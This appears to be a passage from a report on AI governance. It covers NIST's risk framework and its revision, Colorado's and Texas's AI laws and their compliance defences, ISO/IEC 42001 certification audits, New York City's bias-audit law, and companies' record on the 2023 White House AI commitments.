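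The framework comes closest to a prohibition in its guidance on unacceptable risks, such as when a system is already causing severe harm or poses a catastrophic risk. NIST says development and deployment should then stop safely until the organisation can manage the risk. The organisation itself judges whether it can.

Critics can object that a company cannot fail the NIST framework, because NIST states that its actions are not a checklist and lets users select the subcategories they want. A company could adopt six of the 72 subcategories, set itself a generous risk tolerance and truthfully advertise that it uses the framework. A customer would learn almost nothing from this claim. NTIA addresses the same weakness by advising that auditors should apply substantive criteria, whatever the maker has claimed. NIST concedes that using the framework will not by itself create the accountability,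 culture or incentives that effective risk management needs.

Defenders reply that organisations adopt flexible guidance sooner than detailed rules and that it stays useful longer. Version 1.0 was available almost five years before the first of the EU's postponed high-risk duties is due to apply, but that does not show how many organisations adopted it. Organisations can use the framework without registering, so NIST has no complete count of its users. Its online resource centre publishes examples from organisations that have built on the framework, but these do not show how common its use is or how thoroughly most users apply it. NIST also had no evidence in 2023 that the framework makes AI systems more trustworthy. It left that evaluation to future work and encouraged users to assess the effects themselves.

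The argument about ageing is stronger. NIST published version 1.0 two months after ChatGPT's release and was able to add a profile on generative AI 18 months later without rewriting the framework. The four functions suit chatbots as well as older software. But they last because they set no pass marks, which is also why nobody can fail them. A framework with more pass marks would need more frequent revision, since a maximum error rate might be out of date in two years, while advice to document test results will still be sound in ten.

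### NIST's revision and the change of name

NIST expected to formally review the framework no later than 2028, but the White House brought the revision forward. According to NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* web page, the White House told the agency in its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The framework covers these topics in several places, including a Govern category on workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility, one of six, and Measure 2.12, on the environmental impact of training and running models.

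By the summer of 2026, NIST's web pages described version 1.0 as under revision. On 9 December, NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0", for public comment. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", a term the agency now applies to AI in general. It had already used the term in November, when it announced a draft report on attacks against "SI systems" (NIST, 2026).

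Version 2.0 counts as a major revision under NIST's numbering scheme. The basic structure seems likely to stay, since the diagram published with the announcement still shows Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Version 1.0 remains NIST's latest finished framework until version 2.0 is complete.

The revision also shows that a president can have the framework's contents changed without a vote in Congress. A company that dislikes the changes can keep following the old text as long as use of the framework is purely voluntary, but doing so is riskier where a state law refers to the latest version, as Colorado's did and Texas's does.

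### Colorado's defence and its repeal

Colorado's AI Act, signed in May 2024, was an early attempt to give the framework legal consequences. The Colorado General Assembly (2024) required companies that deployed high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. The state's own "high-risk" category covered systems that made, or played a substantial part in making, important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them.

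The act used NIST's framework in two ways. First, most deployers had to run a risk management programme that was reasonable in light of NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or a comparable framework. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international management system standard for AI, against which an outside body can certify an organisation. Whether a programme was reasonable also depended on the deployer's size, the nature of its systems and the sensitivity of its data.

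Second, the framework was part of an affirmative defence, a set of facts that would defeat the state's claim if the company proved them. To use it, a company had to prove that:

1. it had discovered the violation and corrected it;
2. it had done so as a result of feedback that it encouraged, an internal review, or adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave;
3. it otherwise complied with both the latest NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, or with a recognised framework at least as strict as the act, or with one that the attorney general had designated.

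Following NIST's framework was therefore not enough on its own. The additional ISO standard gave the state something more definite to check, because an organisation can fail its requirements. The defence also applied only to cases brought by the attorney general, so a rejected job applicant who sued under another discrimination law could win even if the employer met all three conditions.

Europe's presumption of conformity helps a maker before anyone alleges a violation, while the Colorado defence applied only after a violation, which the company had to correct. The act also contained a presumption closer to the European one. If a deployer had complied with the act's section on deployers and any rules from the attorney general, the law presumed that it had taken reasonable care unless the state proved otherwise.

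No court ruled on what compliance with NIST's framework meant under the act. The act's start date moved from February to 30 June 2026, after which a federal lawsuit challenged it. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, the attorney general, Phillip Weiser, confirmed that he would not enforce the act that summer while its replacement was pending.

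Governor Jared Polis signed the law replacing the Colorado AI Act on 14 May 2026. *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Goodwin, attributes the change to concern about overregulation, also reflected in the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws and the EU's decision to delay its own rules.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) does not mention NIST or ISO and contains no framework defence. It also drops the compulsory risk management programmes and impact assessments. It keeps several duties to inform people, which apply to automated tools that materially influence important decisions in fields such as employment, lending, housing and health care:

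- Developers must tell deployers about a tool's intended uses, its known limitations and the kinds of data used to train it.
- Deployers must notify people that they use such a tool, and explain its role within 30 days of an unfavourable decision.
- People who receive an unfavourable decision can correct inaccurate personal data and ask for a human to reconsider, to the extent that this is commercially reasonable.

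Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before going to court, but not if the company violated the law knowingly or repeatedly. The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a legal challenge by the AI developer xAI could delay it.

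NIST's framework may still be useful to companies in Colorado as a source of evidence. A developer cannot describe its tool's limitations accurately unless it has looked for them. Under the new law, courts hearing certain discrimination cases must also divide fault between developer and deployer, and good test records could help either side show that the other was more to blame. But the court would have to judge those records on their merits, because the law gives no special weight to NIST's framework.

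### The Texas defence

Texas still has a framework defence, under the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*. Governor Greg Abbott signed the act in June 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

The Texas act prohibits far less than Colorado's 2024 act did. Most of its prohibitions for private companies depend on intent. For example, a company may not develop or deploy AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, or in a way intentionally aimed at encouraging suicide or crime. Unequal results alone are not enough to prove intent to discriminate. A company whose recruitment tool accidentally rejects too many women has therefore not broken this act, though it may have broken other discrimination laws.

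A company that does violate the act can escape liability if it discovers the violation in one of four ways:

- through feedback from a developer, a deployer or someone else who believes a violation has occurred;
- through testing, including adversarial testing;
- by following guidelines from state agencies;
- through an internal review, if it "substantially complies" with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile or with another nationally or internationally recognised risk management framework for AI.

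Mondaq's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* describes this as a "self-discovery" exception. The wording requires a framework only for the fourth route, so a company that finds the violation through its own testing does not need to have followed NIST's profile.

### What a company would have to prove in Texas

Suppose a staffing company uses a generative AI chatbot to interview applicants, and a regional manager sets it up to steer older people away from certain jobs. An internal review finds this. The attorney general later receives a complaint and notifies the company that it has violated the act.

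The company can most easily avoid a lawsuit by fixing the problem. Under Texas law, the attorney general cannot sue if, within 60 days, the company cures the violation and provides a written statement with supporting documents, including confirmation that it has changed its internal policies to prevent further violations. The framework defence therefore matters mainly when a company misses the deadline or when the violation cannot be cured. Violations that cannot be cured carry a penalty of $80,000 to $200,000 each.

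If the case reached court, the company could point to the act's general presumption that it had used reasonable care, which the state can rebut. The company would need further evidence to rely on its internal review. Colorado's 2024 act expressly placed the burden of proof on the company. The Texas provision does not assign the burden, but a court would probably expect the company to prove the facts of its own defence.

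The company would first have to show that the review discovered the violation. Dated reports and emails could establish this. The act sets no deadline for discovery, so a court might have to decide whether a review that began after the attorney general's notice would count. The act also does not define "internal review process". A regular procedure with named staff would be more convincing than a search organised by the company's lawyers once it was in trouble.

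Substantial compliance with NIST's profile would be harder to prove, since NIST did not write its guidance as a legal test. The company could identify which of the 12 risk areas matter for a job interview, such as harmful bias and data privacy, and produce records of what it did about each. It would also need good reasons for the actions it left out. The state could reply that a company that never tested its chatbot for age bias had not complied in any way that mattered to this case. Judges would have to decide what counts as adequate use of the profile, which NIST deliberately left to each organisation.

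A company whose recruitment tool scores applicants without generating content would have trouble relying on a profile about generative AI. It could more sensibly argue that NIST's main framework counts as a nationally recognised alternative.

NIST's revision may cause further difficulty because the Texas act names the generative AI profile by its full title and requires compliance with the "most recent version". If NIST issues a successor under the "Super Intelligence" name, a court might have to decide whether it is a new version of the old profile or a different document. The act also accepts other recognised frameworks, which would probably protect a careful company either way. Still, a company that wants to rely on the defence should record which version it followed and when.

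Good records also help before a case begins. After a complaint, the attorney general can demand the metrics a company uses to evaluate its system, the system's known limitations, and a description of its monitoring and safeguards. A company that has worked through Measure and Manage should have most of this on file.

### Federal purchasing and attempts to override state law

Government purchasing can also give voluntary guidance legal force. A federal agency that buys AI can write a contract that requires the supplier to use the framework, and a supplier that doesn't is then liable for breach of contract, even without an AI statute. A clause that only required the supplier to follow the framework would be hard to enforce, much as the Texas defence is hard to interpret. The agency would do better to list the subcategories it cares about and the evidence it expects for each.

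Colorado's 2024 act also exempted AI systems that federal agencies acquired, along with work under contracts with the Commerce Department, the Defense Department or NASA. The exemption did not cover high-risk systems used for decisions about employment or housing.

Federal attempts to override state AI laws threaten what remains of the framework's legal role. While Texas was completing its act, the US Senate was considering a provision to deny federal broadband money to states that regulated AI. Texas had been allocated $3.3 billion of that money, according to Government Technology. Abbott signed the act anyway, but instructed state agencies to protect federal funding if federal law later barred states from enforcing AI rules. The Senate removed the provision in July 2025. President Trump later issued an executive order challenging state AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute,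 but Congress can override state statutes, and federal courts can block those that conflict with federal law or the Constitution.

If Congress or the courts struck down the Texas act, its prohibitions and the defence against them would both disappear. NIST's framework is a federal document, but only state law gives it a role in that defence.

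## Certifying an organisation's management of AI (2023–2026)

NIST does not certify companies that follow its framework, but a company can get a certificate for following ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC published this standard, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system*, in December 2023. No general law requires organisations to adopt it. An organisation that does can pay an outside body to check whether it meets the requirements, and gets a certificate only if it passes.

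ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard, so it covers how an organisation runs its processes, not what its products must do. Organisations of any size that provide or use AI can use it, so both the maker of a recruitment tool and an employer that buys the tool could seek certification.

### Clauses 4 to 10

India adopted the standard without changes as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). The main requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which have the same numbers and titles as those in ISO 9001, on quality, and ISO/IEC 27001, on information security. A company that already follows either standard can extend its procedures to AI.

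The clauses form a plan-do-check-act cycle (Dhiman, 2026, *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*). An organisation plans its work, does it, checks the results and corrects what went wrong. The maker of a recruitment tool would go through the cycle as follows.

Clauses 4 to 7 cover the Plan stage. The company identifies the laws, customers and affected people it must take into account, and decides which of its activities the management system will cover (clause 4). Its top managers adopt an AI policy and put someone in charge of the system (clause 5). The company sets criteria for acceptable risk, assesses its risks, chooses how to treat them and sets objectives (clause 6). It also provides money, competent staff and a way to control documents (clause 7).

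**Do (clause 8).** The company carries out its plans and keeps records of the results. It repeats its risk assessments at planned intervals and whenever it proposes a significant change, such as a new model. It must also control the relevant products and services it buys.

**Check (clause 9).** The company monitors how well the management system works and audits itself at planned intervals, using objective and impartial auditors. Top managers review the results.

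**Act (clause 10).** When the company finds that it has not met a requirement, it corrects the problem and deals with the consequences. It then looks for the cause and checks whether the same thing could happen elsewhere.

As with NIST's framework, the organisation decides how much risk is acceptable. Clause 6 requires criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, but the standard does not set the dividing line. Managers must approve any risk that remains after treatment. A company can therefore meet the standard with a very generous limit, but not if it has no limit or never holds an internal audit.

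### The 38 controls and the statement of applicability

A control is a measure that changes or maintains a risk, such as a policy, a procedure or a technical device. Annex A of the standard lists 38 of them in nine areas:

| Area | Number of controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | 3 | Review the AI policy at planned intervals |
| Internal organisation | 2 | Set up a process for reporting concerns |
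| Resources | 5 | Record the data, tools, computing resources and staff used |
| Impact assessment | 4 | Assess possible effects on individuals and on society |
| System life cycle | 9 | Define how to verify the system, and by what criteria |
| Data | 5 | Record where the data came from |
| Information for others | 4 | Let outsiders report harm |
| Use of AI | 3 | Use the system as its documentation intends |
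| Suppliers and customers | 3 | Divide responsibilities between the parties |

Most of these controls require the organisation to define, document or assess something. Under the control on data quality, for example, the maker of the recruitment tool writes its own requirements for data and ensures that its data meet them. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act is stricter because it requires the data to be relevant and sufficiently representative, regardless of the company's own requirements.

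An organisation does not have to use all 38 controls. It decides which controls its risks call for, then compares its choice with Annex A to make sure it has not missed any necessary ones. It can also add its own. It then lists the necessary controls in a "statement of applicability", which justifies each inclusion and exclusion. An employer that only buys AI might leave out the controls on developing it because its risk assessment gave no reason to include them.

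This statement matters to anyone who relies on the certificate, because two certified companies may have chosen quite different controls. The standard requires an organisation to make its necessary controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate", so an outsider may have to ask for the list and may not get it.

### The impact assessment

An organisation's ordinary risk assessment starts from its own objectives, although it must also consider consequences for individuals and society. Clause 6.1.4 adds an AI system impact assessment, which focuses on people outside the organisation. The organisation must determine how a system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies, taking into account where and in what setting people will use it. It must document the result and consider it in the risk assessment.

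The assessment of the recruitment tool might cover the effects on older applicants whom the tool wrongly rejects and on a town where most large employers use the same tool. The company has to repeat the assessment at planned intervals and when it proposes significant changes.

ISO/IEC 42001 goes further than the AI Act in one respect. The Act does not require ordinary private employers to assess a recruitment tool's effects on fundamental rights, whereas an employer certified to the standard must assess the tool's effects on people if the tool is within the certificate's scope. But the employer decides whether to publish the assessment, and the standard does not forbid using the tool after an unfavourable result.

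### How a certification audit works

Certifiers follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, and since July 2025 they have also had an AI supplement, ISO/IEC 42006. An audit normally goes like this:

1. **Scope.** The client proposes which parts of its organisation and which AI activities the certificate will cover. The certifier reviews the application, chooses a team with suitable knowledge and calculates how long the audit should take.
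2. **Document review (stage 1).** The auditors read the policy, the risk and impact assessments and the statement of applicability. They judge whether the client is ready for a full audit.
3. **Main audit (stage 2).** The auditors examine whether staff follow the documented processes. They interview people, watch work and inspect a sample of records, usually on the client's premises, although they can do some of this remotely. They might pick three updates to the recruitment tool and ask for the risk assessment behind each one.
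4. **Nonconformities.** The auditors report each requirement that the client has not met. A nonconformity is major if it affects the system's ability to achieve its intended results. The client must correct it, and the certifier must verify the correction before issuing a certificate. If that has not happened within six months of stage 2, the certifier has to repeat the stage. For a minor nonconformity, an acceptable plan for correcting it is enough.
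5. **Decision.** People who did not carry out the audit review the report and decide whether to certify.
6. **Surveillance.** The certificate is typically valid for three years. The certifier returns each year to check part of the management system, and carries out a fuller audit before renewing the certificate. It can suspend or withdraw the certificate in the meantime.

Under ISO/IEC 42006, a client that wants to keep source code, raw data or other sensitive material from the auditors must tell the certifier before the audit. The certifier then decides whether it can audit adequately without the material. If it cannot, the audit has to wait until the client arranges access. This gives the certifier some leverage, but much less than an EU notified body, which can test the AI system itself.

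### What ISO/IEC 42006 asks of certifiers

The client chooses and pays its certifier, which creates the same conflict of interest as in other private audits. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification* (2025) is meant to limit this conflict by separating certification from advice. A certifier may not consult for its certification clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and it may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name. It may still teach public courses and point out room for improvement, as long as it does not recommend specific solutions.

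ISO/IEC 42006 also sets minimum qualifications. Each auditor needs:

- education or professional training equivalent to university level;
- at least four years of full-time work in IT or data protection, with a year or more spent on AI;
- 24 hours of training that includes audits of AI management systems;
- at least ten days of auditing, or three management system audits, within the last five years.

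The team as a whole must understand the client's technology and line of business. A team auditing the recruitment tool, for example, would need to know about both language processing and hiring. These rules exclude general auditors with no knowledge of AI, but a year of experience is not much for judging whether a developer's tests were any good. Experienced AI auditors are still scarce, so ISO/IEC lets aspiring team leaders substitute information security audits for some of the AI audits they need, for up to two years after the year of publication.

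A certifier can seek accreditation to show that it meets these requirements. BSI, the British standards and certification company, holds accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from the national bodies of Britain and the Netherlands, and also gained it from the American body ANAB in 2026. Certifiers can sell certificates without accreditation, so a buyer should check whether a certifier has it.

### What a certificate shows

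An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that, within a stated scope, an outside body found that the organisation had the required processes and followed them in the cases it examined. It does not show that a particular AI system is accurate, fair or safe. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certificate to state that it does not authorise labelling products, processes or services. The certificate must also identify the version of the statement of applicability on which it is based, so that a customer knows which document to ask for.

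Suppose the maker of the recruitment tool finds that the tool wrongly rejects 15% of qualified applicants. The company records the figure, assesses the impact, compares it with its own limit of 20% and gets a manager's approval. It could pass the audit, while a competitor with a far better tool could fail because it kept no records of its tests. The certificate still has some value to a customer, who can expect the first company to know its error rate and have someone responsible for it.

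The scope can also be narrow. If a management system covers only one department, the standard treats that department as the "organization" and its heads as "top management". Loyalty Juggernaut (2026), an American maker of software for customer loyalty schemes, announced in September that BSI had certified the management system for the "Agentic Systems" portfolio of its product GRAVTY. Agentic systems are AI systems that can carry out tasks with limited supervision. The announcement states the scope, but a customer who saw only "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" might assume the certificate covered all the company's AI.

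Certification also does not establish that a company obeys the law. Dhiman warns that voluntary certification and legal conformity are not interchangeable, even when a company can use the same records for both. ISO/IEC 42001 became a European standard in 2026, as its Slovenian edition shows (*Information technology*, SIST, 2026). But it gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, whose quality management rules have their own standard, EN 18286. In Texas, a company could argue that ISO/IEC 42001 is one of the frameworks recognised under the state's AI law. It would still have to convince a court that it substantially complied with the standard, and the certificate would be only part of the evidence.

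ISO and IEC designed ISO/IEC 42006 so that a management system certificate can also form part of a wider scheme that certifies products. A product certifier could then avoid repeating some checks, but would still need separate criteria for the product.

### How many organisations have a certificate

ISO's annual survey of certificates first covered ISO/IEC 42001 in its 2025 edition, released in autumn 2026. *ISO Survey 2025*, a summary by Global ACI, the worldwide association of accreditation bodies, reports more than 3.28 million valid certificates across all surveyed standards at the end of 2025. Of these, 1,611,729 were for ISO 9001, 739,390 for the environmental standard ISO 14001, and 599,532 for ISO 45001, which covers health and safety at work.

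The other standards, including the one for AI, account for about 330,000 certificates combined. ISO/IEC 42001 certificates are therefore at most a fifth as common as those for ISO 9001, and probably far rarer, because that total also covers longer-established standards. The survey counts only certificates from accredited certifiers.

### Evidence from older standards

ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for anyone to have followed certified companies for long. Researchers have compared companies that adopted two older standards, ISO 9001 (1987) and ISO 14001 (1996), with companies that did not.

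Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, studied a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California. Those that adopted ISO 9001 were much less likely to go out of business afterwards than similar companies that did not. Among the survivors, sales, employment and average earnings grew faster at the adopters. The adopters' injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not. Matching makes the groups more alike, but it cannot rule out that better-run companies were more likely to seek certification.

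The evidence on ISO 14001 is more relevant to AI, because that standard is also meant to protect people outside the company. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) analysed about 3,700 US industrial facilities and concluded that joining ISO 14001 improved their compliance with government regulations. They suggested that facilities took costly steps they would not have taken alone because they benefited from the standard's good reputation.

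But *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (Aravind and Christmann, 2011) found that, among facilities certified to ISO 14001, those that implemented the standard well had better environmental performance than those that implemented it poorly. A customer who sees only the certificate cannot tell how well a facility has implemented the standard.

These studies make it plausible that ISO/IEC 42001 will improve how some companies handle AI, since it uses the same cycle and the same kind of audit. But it could well reduce harm to people less than ISO 14001 reduced pollution. American factories already had legal emission limits, and inspectors could measure whether they met them. Recruitment tools usually have no such limits and their mistakes are harder to notice, so a company has less to fear if it treats the standard as paperwork.

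AI systems also change faster than most factories. A developer may replace its model several times between an auditor's yearly surveillance visits. The auditor can check whether the developer assessed the risks of each change, but will usually have to rely on the developer's own tests to learn whether the new model is better than the old one.

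## What companies did under the first audit law and the first pledges (2023–2025)

Direct evidence on how companies respond to checks on AI, rather than to older standards, begins in July 2023, when New York City started enforcing a law that requires bias audits of hiring software and seven AI developers made voluntary commitments to the White House.

### New York's bias audit law

Local Law 144, enacted in 2021, bars employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), no other jurisdiction had required such audits of commercial products before.

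The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. Its guide for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), explains that the law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to assess candidates for a job or promotion tied to an office in the city. This includes early-stage screening but not searches for people who have not yet applied.

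The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. Suppose two employers buy the same recruitment tool. One interviews the 20 applicants with the highest scores. The other gives the score 30% of the weight, and a written test and a recruiter's rating 35% each. Only the first needs an audit.

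The employer is responsible for the audit, although the software's vendor may arrange one for its customers. The auditor may not work for either company, have a financial interest in either, or have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. This makes the audit a third-party check, but DCWP does not approve auditors. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates who live in the city ten business days before using the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

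### The impact ratio

The auditor calculates the tool's selection rate, the share of applicants it selects, for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The impact ratio compares each group with the one that does best:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply for a job, and the tool selects 100 of the men and 54 of the women. The selection rates are 50% and 36%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.36 ÷ 0.50 = 0.72. If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample.

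US federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 does not adopt this rule of thumb, known as the "four-fifths rule", or set any other minimum, so under that law the employer in the example could publish its 0.72 and keep using the tool. Other laws still prohibit discrimination, and a rejected applicant could cite the published figure in court. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine for ignoring the audit law at $547,500 a year and point out that a discrimination case can cost much more. An employer with a bad result therefore has a financial reason to hide it.

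### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits as a job seeker might. Wright and colleagues gave them a random sample of 391 employers, drawn from a list that included recent employers of Cornell graduates. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, looking through its website and pages on two job sites. The researchers checked the students' findings, and Consumer Reports emailed the employers to ask whether the students had missed anything.

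One study found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had posted both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

The 95% of employers without a visible audit did not necessarily break the law. An employer may not use such a tool, may not know about the law, or may have decided that its tool is out of scope. It may still be looking for an auditor, or have an audit that it chose not to publish. It may have posted the documents where the students did not find them, or it may send its notices by email or post. Some of these explanations involve a violation and others do not, and outsiders cannot tell which applies. The researchers call this "null compliance".

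Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Nobody outside those companies could check this, because it depended on how much weight their recruiters gave to a tool's score. One employer said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York, which suggests that the law changed some behaviour without producing an audit.

Published audits probably show better results than the average audit, though nobody knows by how much. Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule, but auditors told interviewers in a companion study that many tools on the market fail that rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer in the city had removed a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search.

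### What the published audits left out

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations, covering 116 audits of particular tools and positions. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had an audit in the collection.

In this larger collection, 53% of the audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This differs less from Wright and colleagues' result than it seems to, because a single audit can contain dozens of ratios. The low ratios all came from comparisons of racial groups or of combinations of race and sex, not from comparisons of men with women alone.

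Missing data made many of the ratios unreliable. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the law leaves them out of the calculation. In the example above, suppose another 50 applicants had not stated their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the selection rate for women would be 54 out of 200, or 27%, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.72 to 0.54. If the tool selected all 50 instead, the ratio would rise to 1.04.

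Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They assumed that all the missing applicants belonged to one group, which they acknowledge is extreme. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

Employers sometimes posted audits based on data that was not their own. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, even if they recruit for different jobs, and readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. When there is too little historical data, auditors may use test data, for which DCWP sets no requirements. About 16% of the reports used test data. One auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the results did not measure how the tool treats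 real people.

Gerchick and colleagues also found 2024 successors to only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023. A missing audit is again weak evidence of noncompliance, because an employer that has stopped using a tool does not need a new audit.

### The Comptroller's review and the city's answer

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review found the system "ineffective".

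The Comptroller's staff tested the complaints procedure by calling 311, the city's information line. Three-quarters of their calls about hiring tools were misdirected and never reached DCWP. They also re-examined 32 companies whose published audits DCWP had already checked. They found at least 17 potential violations, whereas DCWP had found one problem. This comparison shows that DCWP's checks were superficial, but it doesn't cover employers that had published no audit.

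*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt of DCI, reports that DCWP saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. DCI is a consultancy that sells bias audits, so it stands to gain from stricter enforcement. DCWP's first point is weak, since few people are likely to complain successfully when most calls are misrouted and applicants cannot tell whether the law covers the tool that rejected them.

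DCWP fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It promised to handle complaints properly, consult the city's technology office and monitor whether employers renew their audits. But it declined to study why so few people complain, set up a process for finding violators without a complaint, or fully investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. Those refusals matter most for employers that post nothing, because DCWP has no audit to review on their websites.

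Sam Levine, who led consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, became DCWP commissioner in early 2026, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given him more money, staff and technical capacity. Algorithmic decision-making is among Levine's early priorities. In October he described a strategy of enforcing existing laws against technology companies, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated hiring tools affect employees. More staff will help DCWP check the audits it can see, but it would have to ask employers how they use their tools to find the others.

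### The White House commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies made eight promises about generative AI, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities and protecting their weights, or parameters, from theft. The White House attached no penalties and created no way to monitor compliance.

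*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. For the promise to empower "trust and safety" teams, for example, a company had to identify such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or authority. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, agreeing on 76%, and the whole group settled the rest.

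The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), while Apple came last with 13%. The averages for each promise varied even more:

| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark or trace AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on capabilities, limits and risks | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 53% |
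| Test models internally and externally for dangers | 35% |
| Help address society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 23% |

The high score for marking content is misleading because half the companies made no audio or image models and received most of their points automatically. The eight that made such models still averaged 84%.

Signatories scored lowest on protecting model weights, whether the score is 17%, as in Wang and colleagues' summary, or 23%, as in their results. The difference corresponds to giving Palantir either no points or full marks. Some signatories hardly develop models, so this promise did not suit them well, but Meta, which does develop them, also scored zero.

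The companies that signed in July 2023 did better, averaging 69% against 45% for the September group. Wang and colleagues think it more likely that the first group's business practices already fitted the promises better, so the gap does not show that signing earlier made companies more careful.

### Disclosure and conduct

A score of zero meant that the researchers had not found enough public evidence. Only one of the eight promises was about publishing anything, so a company could fulfill the other seven without showing it publicly and still score badly. This is clearest for security, because disclosing details of how a company guards its model weights could help someone steal them.

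The scores could also make a company look better than its conduct justified. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Several indicators were so vague that almost any reasonable step would satisfy them.

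The companies' own accounts do not establish whether they kept their pledges. In 2024, MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories how they had kept them, and six replied. Some companies also published statements, parts of which Wang and colleagues disputed. For instance, Meta counted its public releases as "information sharing", whereas the researchers looked for sharing beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its rewards for reporting security flaws but did not specify that they covered its AI systems. Anthropic set up a page listing the actions it says it has taken on each commitment, which at least gives outsiders specific claims to check.

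Sixteen companies, including Samsung, the French developer Mistral AI and China's Zhipu.ai, made further promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. These centre on safety frameworks, in which a developer says which severe risks it tracks and what it will do about them. An outsider can check whether a company has published its framework, but needs inside information to learn whether the company follows it. Some laws now require the largest developers to publish their frameworks, and the 2026 White House accord provides for the outside auditors that the 2023 commitments lacked.

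### Comparing a law with a promise

New York's 5% and the White House average of 53% measure different things, so they don't show that promises work better than laws. The 5% is a share of employers, many of which may have had no duty to publish anything, while the 53% is a share of points earned by 16 companies that had all volunteered. Those companies also had more to gain from openness, since describing safety tests may attract customers, whereas an employer that publishes a low impact ratio may be sued.

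Neither body of evidence includes a measurement from before the law or the promises, so neither can show that hiring became fairer or that models became safer. Researchers studying the White House promises had a known list of the companies they applied to. New York has no such list of employers covered by its law, so researchers can count those that complied but not those that failed to.

The New York evidence is therefore a poor guide to mandatory checks in general, because the law let employers decide whether it applied to them, required no central register of audits and was weakly enforced. Wright and colleagues recommend defining the law's scope by the tool's purpose, regardless of how much weight an employer says it gives the score, and collecting all audits in one place.

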